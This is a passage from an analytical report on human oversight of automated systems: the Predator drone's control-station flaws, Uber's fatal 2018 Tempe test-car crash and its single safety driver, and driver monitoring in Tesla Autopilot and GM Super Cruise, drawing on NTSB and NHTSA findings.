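| Head-up display | Some symbols lacked contrast, and a weak link obscured others | Readings were hardest to make out when the connection was poor |
| Menus | Information could be several pages deep | Time spent searching |
| Autopilot | The head-up display did not show its status, and switching it off took four menus | Doubt about what was flying the aircraft, and about seven seconds to take over |
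| Function keys | The sequence for the lights was almost the same as the one for cutting the engine | A slip could stop the engine |
| Critical commands | They had no protection against accidental use | One pilot erased the aircraft's working memory in flight |
| Warnings | They did not command attention, and some had no sound | A crew could miss the start of a problem |

The autopilot is the clearest case of poor oversight design. The crew could always overrule it, but not quickly, because the stick and pedals had no effect while it was on and the pilot had to go through the menus first. At a cruising speed of 70 knots, a Predator travels about 250 metres in seven seconds, which is tolerable at 20,000 feet but could be disastrous near the ground. A quick override also mattered because the autopilot could command manoeuvres extreme enough to overstress the aircraft.

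Researchers could study some of these problems with fairly simple experiments. The pilot could often see a wider area than the sensor operator but had to describe a target's position aloud. When Draper and Ruff let the pilot mark the spot on screen, so that a line on the operator's display pointed towards it, crews designated targets in roughly half the time. In another trial, the control stick shook in turbulence. This made pilots more aware of the turbulence, but the shaking was so strong that it made landing harder.

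### What the mishap studies counted

Investigators agree that the interface contributed to Predator accidents, but their estimates of how often vary widely. Williams examined twelve Predator accidents from the most serious class, using summaries dated December 1999 to December 2003. He classified them by the causes stated in the reports, the opinions of safety staff and his own judgement. Human factors contributed to eight, the highest share among the five types of military drone he studied. Only two of those eight, or a sixth of the twelve, involved display design.

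Tvaryanas's report gives a much higher figure. According to Williams, it found that accident reports discussed the interface in 89 per cent of Predator accidents and cited it as a cause in 44 per cent. Those percentages would fit a sample of as few as nine accidents, so one or two cases could change them a lot. Tvaryanas's category was also broader and included warnings and the autopilot as well as displays.

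The choice of category matters because a bad interface can cause what looks like a crew error. Williams discusses the erased memory as a procedural error but adds that it was remarkable a pilot could do this in flight at all. The Army had similarly classified Patriot's problems as training deficiencies. If investigators record only the last wrong action, they will undercount the designs that made that action easy.

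Two larger studies came from the Air Force. A March 2005 report, described in Adams (2005), re-examined 221 drone mishaps across the US services from 1994 to 2003, using a standard scheme for classifying human error. It found human factors in 60 per cent of them and interface problems in fifteen Predator mishaps. Nine years after the demonstration ended, Tvaryanas, a co-author of the report, told Adams that the ground station needed "a thorough human factors evaluation".

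Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, then examined all 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents on file at the Air Force Safety Center for fiscal years 1997 to 2005. Crew members' actions had contributed to 48. Using a statistical method for finding causes that tend to occur together, the study traced 57 per cent of these crew-related cases to patterns consistent with failures to perceive the situation correctly. It attributed most mishaps to underlying problems in the organization and the technological environment. The 57 per cent is what one would expect from a station that hid information, but crews can misread a situation for other reasons, so the figure doesn't measure interface faults.

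In later data, crews seemed more to blame. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the psychologist Robert Nullmeyer told a conference that equipment had been the main factor in mishaps from 1997 to 2006, but that human error accounted for 83 per cent of more recent ones. He listed gaps in skill and knowledge, poor coordination, and attention focused too narrowly. The 2005 study had linked narrow attention partly to instruments and automation, so Nullmeyer's figure does not rule out the control station as a cause, or show how many of those errors a better station would have prevented.

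### Endsley's assessment

Mica Endsley, an engineer who specialized in how operators keep track of a situation, criticized the control stations for the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper (MQ-9), as she was leaving the post of Air Force chief scientist. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RPA Cockpit, Mental Overhaul* reports her saying that the Air Force had rushed the stations into service without human-factors engineering. They were "designed by engineers for engineers", and crews had to "hunt" for information on badly placed displays. She described the stations as "kluged together" to meet an urgent operational need.

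Endsley's description of the station fits the earlier studies well. Her claim that remotely piloted aircraft had "six times the rate of accidents" of manned ones is harder to assess, because the magazine gives neither the period nor the aircraft she was comparing. Tvaryanas and Thompson put Predator losses at 14.2 per 100,000 flight hours in the five years to fiscal 2005, against 3.0 for the U-2 spy plane and 1.6 for the A-10 attack aircraft. Predator's rate was almost five times the U-2's and almost nine times the A-10's, so six is plausible, but the ratio depends on which aircraft are compared. The ratio also cannot isolate the effect of the station, since Predator was a much cheaper aircraft, and Williams notes that cost-cutting made drones in general less reliable.

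### Would a slower route have done better?

Defenders of the ACTD route could point to the drone programmes that preceded it. According to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (1999), the Pentagon had cancelled at least nine since the Vietnam War after spending $4 billion on them. One of them, Aquila, took eight years and $1 billion before testing showed that it did not meet requirements. Predator was flying over Bosnia less than two years after its contract, and the Pentagon committed to buying more only after users had tried it and knew they wanted it.

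Crews flying over Bosnia also found that Predator could not see through cloud and that ice formed on its wings, so the contractor added a radar and a de-icing system. In the 1999 report, GAO cited Predator as evidence that demonstrations led to better buying decisions, although it had criticized the rush into production ten months earlier. The two judgements are compatible, because Bosnia was good evidence that the aircraft was worth having but not that the station was ready for ordinary crews.

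The normal acquisition process did not guarantee a good interface either. The Army's Hunter drone went through it, yet Williams describes an accident in which someone on the ground crew had switched off the Hunter's autopilot and no display showed this to the pilot. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2006) praised the Predator programme for developing its larger model in a more orderly way than Global Hawk, another drone that had begun as an ACTD, but it compared their cost, schedule and performance, not their crew consoles.

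Bypassing normal acquisition therefore probably doesn't fully explain the bad station. Some of its faults are harder to excuse because they could have been found without sending the drone to war. Anyone comparing the key sequences at a desk could have noticed that the one for the lights was nearly the same as the one for stopping the engine. Williams concluded that many of the drone accidents he reviewed "could have been anticipated through an analysis of the user interfaces". He added that fixing such problems early in the design need not cost more. Urgency is a good reason to send an aircraft while some questions are still open, but a much weaker reason to skip a check like that or to leave the fault in place for years.

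### The replacement station

Alternatives existed well before Endsley spoke. In 2007, Raytheon, the maker of Patriot, was promoting a new control station designed with two former Predator operators. AIN's *New UAV control system may cut Predator losses* (2007) quotes a Raytheon employee comparing the existing displays to "an engineering diagnostics station". Raytheon had a product to sell, but its criticism closely matches Endsley's.

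Endsley expected a new Air Force station to be ready in 2017 and to fix some of the problems. This was probably General Atomics' Block 50. According to Host (2019), in *New ground control station controls MQ-9 for the first time*, it first controlled a Reaper in January 2019, from the company's site in California. The Air Force had retired the MQ-1, the original Predator, in 2018. If Endsley meant Block 50, the station was not ready by 2017 and came too late for the MQ-1.

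Predator therefore fits the "partly caught up" outcome. The Air Force supplied a trained squadron in 1996 and was working on a better head-up display by 2004, though Williams warned that the new design would not solve all the known problems. The MQ-1 retired about 23 years after its first Bosnia missions in 1995. The lag continues for its successor even after the Block 50 flight, because that was a manufacturer's first flight, not a test with ordinary crews. Testing with ordinary crews is especially important because the new station lets one person do the work of two.

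The older equipment also remains in use. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Adapts Ground Control Station To Fly MQ-9B* (June 2026) lists the US Air Force among the users of its Block 30 station. The company designed Block 30 for the Reaper, so its continued use does not prove that the faults of 2004 persist. But nine years after the date Endsley gave, the Air Force had not fully replaced the earlier generation, and General Atomics was adapting it to fly a newer aircraft.

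## Uber's test cars and the safety driver

A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving test car, watches it drive and takes over if it makes a mistake. Unlike the crew of a Patriot battery or a Predator, the driver has familiar controls and can see the surroundings directly. Uber relied on a single safety driver in Tempe, Arizona, where one of its test cars killed a pedestrian on 18 March 2018. The contests that first showed what driverless cars could do had used a much more cautious arrangement.

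### The DARPA contests

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held three races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007. Nobody rode in the vehicles or steered them remotely. Under DARPA's *Rules* for the first race, the agency was responsible for each vehicle from the start line to the finish. DARPA supplied a wireless emergency stop that could either pause a vehicle or shut it down completely, and each team had to demonstrate both functions before the race. The agency also planned to clear other traffic from the desert route but warned that it could not guarantee this.

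In DARPA's 2004 Grand Challenge, the best driverless vehicle covered about 7 miles of the 142-mile course. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. DARPA (2006) told Congress that staff in a control vehicle had followed each entrant and could stop it with a switch, while a command centre tracked them all. Officials halted one slow entrant at sunset to protect the crew following it.

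The 2007 race took place on the streets of a disused air base in California. Eleven robots shared the course with thirty cars driven by professionals. DARPA had fitted the professionals' cars with safety cages and racing seats, and its command centre could stop every robot at once.

The supervisors were needed. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why it Happened*, by Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, lists seven collisions or close calls between robots during the six-hour race. In one, officials had stopped a robot so that another could pass, but the second robot's software could not handle the situation and began to merge into the first. Officials paused the second robot just in time. In another, they paused two robots only after the robots had touched. The collisions caused nothing worse than scrapes, because the robots were moving slowly on a closed course.

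DARPA had decided who would supervise each robot, what they could see and what they could stop. The entry test showed that the stop switch worked, but not that an official would press it in time. The closed course partly made up for that uncertainty.

A company testing on public roads cannot clear the streets or put every other driver in a safety cage. Following each test car with a second crewed vehicle would be expensive, and the crew behind might not see what was in front of the test car. Moving the supervisor into the driver's seat solves both problems but makes it harder for the supervisor to stay alert. A safety driver watches a car that usually works, on the same roads, shift after shift, whereas the DARPA supervisors watched unfamiliar machines for a day, and almost half the field was out of the 2007 race by mid-morning.

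### What Uber asked of its operators

The fullest account of Uber's arrangement is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but does not assign legal blame.

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted Volvo XC90s with its own driving system, which did all the driving on pre-mapped routes. The safety drivers, whom Uber called "vehicle operators", had to watch the road and the system, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. They also had to note unusual events on a tablet. Braking, steering or accelerating switched the system off immediately, so the operators didn't have the Predator pilots' trouble with menus.

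Uber originally put two people in each car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other sat alongside and recorded events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber combined the two jobs. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording easy enough for one person to do both, and that the change let it run more cars. But the operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody else was in the car to notice if they stopped watching.

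A camera faced the operator, but managers said they made only occasional spot-checks, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody can work out how common phone use was.

The operator in the Tempe crash, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her videos before the crash. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

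### The brakes that were switched off

The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Both were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the car's brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

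Uber's own system had weaker emergency braking. Its engineers worried that the computer would brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so the system delayed hard braking for one second. In that time it could check the hazard, or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the hazard remained, the system braked firmly only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

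This made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency. The tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, which would not have shown her that the computer was having trouble identifying an object, so she had to spot the danger by watching the road.

### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m., Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The test car was approaching at about 44 mph and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The table combines the car's data with video of the operator.

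| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, registers an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Reclassifies the object as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
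| 2.6 | Reclassifies the object as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies a bicycle directly in its path and starts the one-second delay | Looking down |
| About 1 | Holds back from braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
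| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Herzberg died at the scene.

The system detected Herzberg in good time but never identified that she was crossing the road. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object. It then predicted her path from her latest classification, assuming that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane and that an unknown object would stay still. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it could not have assigned her the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.

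Removing the one-second delay alone would have changed little, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. By a rough calculation, if the car had braked within that limit from the moment the computer detected the emergency, it would still have been going about 35 mph at impact.

Volvo's automatic braking would probably have done much better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and the system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British organization, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy and a standard XC90, which either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

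### Findings on the operator

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that she had not.

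An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, which the NTSB concluded would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. A police officer who drove the car towards the site at night could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet. The officer's task was easier than the operator's, since the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. But investigators also found the street lighting adequate and the view unobstructed.

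Investigators described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, their term for poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails. This fits the general evidence, and Uber's record would have encouraged complacency. Its cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. But Vasquez put the phone in place before leaving the garage, so she had decided to break the rule before the drive could bore her. Her 73 earlier trips may help explain that decision, as the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, suggested, but it was still voluntary.

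### Findings on Uber and Arizona

The NTSB found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about complacency. Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. It used motorized dummies on a closed course to train operators for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, but its software did not account for such pedestrians. In effect, Uber relied on its operators to watch for these pedestrians, and then cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

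Each of these decisions had a technical or practical justification, since false alarms and conflicting radars are real problems for a system under development. But each also removed a safeguard and made the remaining operator more important, while Uber rarely checked whether operators were paying attention. A second person would probably have discouraged Vasquez from watching television, and could have warned her about Herzberg.

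Arizona's transport department contributed to the crash through "insufficient oversight" of testing. A 2015 order from the governor let companies test without applying for permission, provided that someone inside or outside the car could direct it if necessary. A second order, issued less than three weeks before the crash, required a written statement of compliance with basic conditions, but only for cars with nobody inside. Uber always had an operator aboard, so it did not have to file anything. Arizona treated a person in the seat as sufficient oversight without asking what that person could see or how anyone checked that they were looking. This closely resembles the "warm body" standard that Hawley criticized in air defence.

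Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. But by November 2019, the state had not changed its rules, and other companies could still test there as Uber had. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for inattentive operators, and have experts review it before allowing tests. It also listed Herzberg's crossing as a contributing factor, noting that she had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

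### The case against the operator

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). KTNV reported that completing probation would reduce the conviction to a misdemeanour.

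The safety driver had broken an explicit rule, whereas the Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand had acted much as the Army had trained him to. Punishing her was easier to justify, but it could not have fixed the oversight design, and Uber had resumed testing long before her case ended.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them on 20 December 2018. By then it had made these changes:

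- Two people rode in each car again, and the one in the driver's seat no longer had to record events.
- A new camera system sounded a chime when that person looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.
- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority.
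- Uber's system no longer waited a second before braking, and it would brake hard even if it could only reduce the force of a crash.
- The software kept an object's history when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- Operators spent no more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat, with a compulsory break after two.
- A separate safety department took over operator training, and any employee could ask for testing to stop.

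Uber also made the supervisors' job easier. It limited tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and capped speed at 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe, which cuts braking distance by about two-thirds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

### Whether others followed

Pennsylvania responded most directly. In July 2018 it published guidance for companies testing self-driving cars, and officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance. Applicants had to explain how they would deal with tired or inattentive operators. Above 25 mph, they needed either two operators or one with enhanced training. The scheme was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had applied by late 2019, and all used two operators.

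Uber's influence on other developers is harder to establish. Fortune (2019) reported that companies such as General Motors' Cruise used two safety drivers, but some may have done so before the crash, in which case Uber was returning to an existing practice. California had required permits and operator training since 2014. In June 2019, 21 states had no rules on testing self-driving cars, and the federal regulator invited companies to submit safety reports but did not require them. Sixteen companies had submitted one by that November, while California alone had issued 62 testing permits. The NTSB cautioned that no comprehensive study had measured whether state rules made testing safer.

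### A repair within nine months

Uber's programme comes closer than Patriot or Predator to the "caught up" outcome. Uber added the main missing safeguards within nine months of the crash, and about 27 months after September 2016, when its records of incidents in autonomous mode begin. It is unclear whether Uber completed the final step, testing those safeguards. The NTSB describes new training, written exams and driving tests, but no trial of whether a pair of operators would catch a staged failure after hours of uneventful driving. The NTSB said only that the changes "begin" to address the problem. On a strict reading, Uber had therefore only partly caught up when it resumed testing its cars.

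The repair was quick partly because Uber already had most of what it needed. The Volvo had its own emergency brakes, the cars had carried two people until a few months before the crash, and a camera already faced the operator. This also makes the original omissions harder to excuse, since Uber could have made many of these changes before anyone died. Uber's safety drivers were also employees, so it could order them to work in pairs and on camera, whereas a carmaker has much less control over the people who buy its cars.

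## Driver monitoring in Tesla Autopilot and GM Super Cruise

Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise give car owners much the same job that Uber gave its safety drivers. The system steers, controls the speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver supervises. The industry calls this Level 2, or partial automation. Owners get no special training and no manager reviews videos of them, so the car has to do any monitoring.

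Tesla added Autopilot to many of its Model S cars through a software update in the autumn of 2015, according to Car and Driver's *GM Content to Take Slow Lane Toward “Super Cruise” Autonomous Features*. Autopilot monitored drivers through the steering wheel. GM began selling Super Cruise two years later and used a camera pointed at the driver.

### Judging attention by hand or by eye

Autopilot measured torque, the turning force of a driver's hands on the steering wheel. The weight of resting hands was enough to register. If the sensor detected no torque for long enough, the dashboard displayed "Hold Steering Wheel". A chime followed, then a louder chime and a final message, and then the car slowed to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. Touching the wheel restarted the sequence. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports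 that in the software of early 2016, the first message appeared after one to five minutes at speeds above 45 mph and usually did not appear at lower speeds.

Detecting hands on the wheel doesn't reliably show whether a driver is paying attention. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and one who watches the road with both hands in their lap will eventually get a warning. Drivers can also try to fool the sensor by hanging a weight on the wheel.

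Super Cruise's camera sits on top of the steering column. According to Electrek, it uses infrared lights to track the driver's head position and work out where the driver is looking. This comes closer to measuring what matters, because driving is mainly a visual task. The camera also made it possible for GM to let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

Camera-based monitoring also has weaknesses. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in early 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, which also monitors the driver with a camera. In San Antonio, a Ford hit a stationary car at about 75 mph, killing the stationary car's driver. During the last five seconds, the Ford's driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and otherwise looked at the central screen. Each glance reset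 the timer for the next warning but was too short for him to take in the danger. He looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

The other crash, in Philadelphia, killed two people. The camera recorded the Ford's driver as looking through the windscreen, but a still image showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position, in the same model of car, and asked him to look at a phone. The system consistently recorded him as looking at the road. The driver in the crash was also impaired and speeding, so the camera's mistake was one of several likely factors.

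Even an accurate camera can't detect what a driver is thinking about. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies automated driving, told Fortune (2024) that a driver can have their eyes on the road and still be "a million miles away".

### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car passed underneath the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. Autopilot had not detected the lorry, and the driver had not braked or steered. He had last touched the controls almost two minutes earlier, when he raised the cruising speed to 74 mph.

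Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the sensor detected his hands for 25 seconds of that, or about 1 per cent. He received seven visual warnings, and six of them progressed to the first chime. Each time he responded before the second chime and could keep using Autopilot. The longest stretch without detected hands lasted nearly six minutes.

The car driver ignored the manual's instruction to keep his hands on the wheel at all times, but he stayed within the limits that the software enforced. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage for long periods. Investigators could not establish what he had been doing instead of watching the road.

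A better attention check might have saved the driver killed near Williston, but so might a restriction on where Autopilot worked. According to the manual, Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was for highways that vehicles can join only by ramps, where lorries do not turn across traffic. The road he was on was not that kind of highway. Tesla's software could identify the type of road but did not use this information to restrict where Autopilot worked.

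Tesla tightened the software in September 2016. A driver who triggered three warnings of a set level lost Autosteer for an hour or until the car restarted. On the roads Tesla preferred, at speeds above 45 mph, the first message appeared after two minutes without hands detected on the wheel, or three minutes when following another vehicle. A car travelling at 74 mph covers almost two and a half miles in two minutes. A United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems, due to take effect in early 2018, set the limit at 15 seconds.

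### A film without the interventions

In October 2016, five months after the Williston crash, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving itself through streets and along a highway before parking. The video opened with the text "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted it on Twitter as evidence that "Tesla drives itself".

The best account of how Tesla made the video is the sworn testimony that Ashok Elluswamy, its director of Autopilot software, gave in July 2022 in a lawsuit over a later fatal crash. Reuters reported on the transcript the following January. According to the version in Claims Journal, the video showed the car stopping at a red light and pulling away at a green one, which Tesla's system could not do at the time. Boing Boing (2023) added that the car followed a predetermined route and that human drivers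 intervened during filming.

Xural's *Tesla’s 2016 video promoting self-driving technology was staged, company’s engineer testifies* quotes Elluswamy's testimony defending the video. He said Tesla meant it "to portray what was possible to build into the system", not to show what customers could buy in 2016. Prototype films often do this, but viewers could not tell how much of the driving still depended on a person, because Tesla left out the moments when one took over. The video contradicted the manual, which presented the driver as essential. There is no good evidence that the video persuaded any particular owner to stop watching the road.

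### A recommendation to six carmakers

In September 2017, the NTSB recommended that Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla find a better way to sense whether a driver was paying attention and to alert one who wasn't. It also asked these six carmakers, which did not include GM, to stop their systems from working in conditions for which they were not designed.

Companies usually answer the board within 90 days. By February 2020, Tesla had still sent no formal response to the officials who track recommendations, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla to Face Fresh Autopilot Scrutiny After Company Snubs NTSB*. In October 2021 the board's new chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla that it was the only one of six companies that had not replied. By then Tesla was letting some customers try its more ambitious "Full Self-Driving" software on public roads. PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla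 to limit where Autopilot can operate* quotes her complaint that it was doing so "without first addressing the very design shortcomings" behind three fatal crashes.

Tesla had changed its warnings several times without answering the letter. But Musk had rejected the most obvious alternative, eye tracking, which he called "ineffective" in a 2018 tweet that The Drive's *NTSB Blames Smartphone Use, Tesla’s ‘Completely Inadequate’ Tech* recalls. In March 2026, the NTSB still rated one of the six companies' responses as unacceptable and the other five as acceptable. It did not name the company, but it was most likely Tesla, which had earlier failed to respond.

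### Mountain View

The lawsuit in which Elluswamy testified concerned Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. His Model X was on Autopilot when it steered left out of its lane, towards a concrete barrier where the highway divided. It was then about 5.9 seconds and 560 feet from the crash cushion in front of the barrier, according to CollisionWeek (2020). The sensor detected no hands on the wheel from then until the impact.

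In this case the torque sensor's reading was correct, but it did not change the outcome. An attentive driver could probably have corrected the steering in six seconds, but Tesla's warning intervals were minutes long. Fortune (2020) reported that the car had warned Huang twice during the drive and that the sensor had not detected his hands for about a third of it.

The NTSB found that Huang had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. It also cited his overreliance on Autopilot and the system's limitations as causes, and concluded that Tesla's ineffective monitoring had "facilitated the driver's complacency" (The Nation Thailand, *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*). At the hearing, a staff member said Tesla had first released Autopilot as a "beta" and planned to improve it as bugs came to light. Board vice chairman Landsberg replied that if a system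 had known bugs, trouble was "probably pretty foreseeable" (KQED, *Apple Engineer Killed in Tesla Crash Was Playing Smartphone Game, NTSB Says*).

The NTSB can only recommend changes, so it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates cars and can order recalls, to investigate whether Autopilot posed an unreasonable risk.

### Tesla's defence

Tesla's first argument is that the driver is responsible. In the recall report it filed with NHTSA in December 2023, Tesla states that whenever Autosteer is on, "the driver is the operator of the vehicle" and must keep their hands on the wheel, watch the road and intervene as needed. Tesla gives owners the same instructions in the manual and dashboard warnings. Huang and the Williston driver both disregarded them.

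Tesla also argues that its safety record is good. In a statement to Consumer Reports, it cited billions of miles driven on Autopilot and its own data, in which drivers using the system were safer than those driving without assistance.

NHTSA's investigation bears on both arguments. It began in August 2021 with eleven crashes involving stopped emergency vehicles and grew to cover 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes 489 because the data were poor, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. Of the other 467 crashes, 211 were frontal collisions that an attentive driver could have avoided or made less severe. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autopilot's steering by accident.

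For 109 of the frontal collisions, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible:

| Time visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

Most of these drivers had time to act, but in 135 crashes with usable data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers did not brake or braked only in the last second. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the drivers in these crashes had nonetheless met Tesla's requirements for showing they were engaged.

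The main weakness in the argument from responsibility is that a driver can be fully to blame even when the car's monitoring relied on a poor proxy for attention. Blaming the driver also doesn't protect other people on the road. In March 2023, a Tesla travelling at highway speed hit a child who was getting off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA thought an attentive driver would have seen the bus and the child in time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Four months later, someone died when another Tesla hit a lorry crossing a rural highway in Virginia, much as in Williston seven years earlier.

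Autosteer also resisted when a driver tried to adjust the car's path, and if the driver turned the wheel harder, it switched off while cruise control stayed on. The competing systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and called the company an "industry outlier" for combining weak monitoring with a permissive driving system.

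These findings cannot show how often Autopilot drivers stop paying attention, because NHTSA studied crashes and did not count the drivers who saw a hazard and braked. Autopilot could lead to many avoidable crashes of this kind and still prevent more of other kinds, as Tesla's figures are meant to show.

### Comparing unlike roads

A crash rate for Autopilot is informative only when compared with the rate for manual driving on similar roads. If drivers crashed once every four million miles on highways and once every million miles in towns, and Autopilot had no effect on either rate, it would still appear four times safer if people used it only on highways and drove manually only in towns. Tesla designed basic Autosteer for highways, so the company's figures are susceptible to this problem. Differences in the age of the cars and drivers, the weather and the time of day can also distort the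 comparison.

Counting crashes is also difficult. Tesla receives automatic reports mainly when an airbag or a similar device deploys, and it usually bases its published rates on these crashes. Airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes in the US, so comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would make Teslas look more than five times safer than cars that crash equally often. Comparing Teslas with Autopilot on and off avoids this mistake, but doesn't account for differences in the roads they are driven on.

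The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, made a fairer comparison. It compared some Nissan and BMW models that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-prevention features such as automatic braking. After adjusting for other differences, it found no lower crash rate for the partly automated cars, according to the NTSB. The study did not include Teslas, so it can't refute the company's claim, but it suggests that the safety gains come from emergency braking and similar features, which drivers can have without automated steering.

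### The recall and the inquiry into its remedy

Tesla agreed in December 2023 to recall 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. It did not accept NHTSA's analysis and said it was acting to resolve the investigation. It issued another software update, which added more prominent warnings, extra checks when drivers used Autosteer off the highway or near traffic lights, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update had reached 2,007,492 cars, almost 99 per cent, by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

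On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened an inquiry into whether the update from Tesla's unusually large recall worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and says that part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it.

Twenty crashes are weak evidence that the remedy failed. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 18 a month. Twenty in the first four and a half months after the recall is a far lower rate, although the later count was preliminary and some cars had the update for only part of that time. NHTSA's test of the camera is more worrying. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), when investigators covered the camera inside the car, they found no difference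 between the old and new software in when the warnings began. This suggests that a driver could undo much of the improvement by blocking the camera.

More than two and a half years later, NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion. Tesla has since promoted a more capable product, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also drives on city streets and still requires the driver to watch. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) expanded a separate investigation into whether Tesla's system detects when its view of the road has deteriorated, and what warning it gives the driver. Driver monitoring cannot solve that problem, because a driver who is watching the road may still not realize that the cameras no longer have a clear view of it.

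### Whether GM waited for the camera

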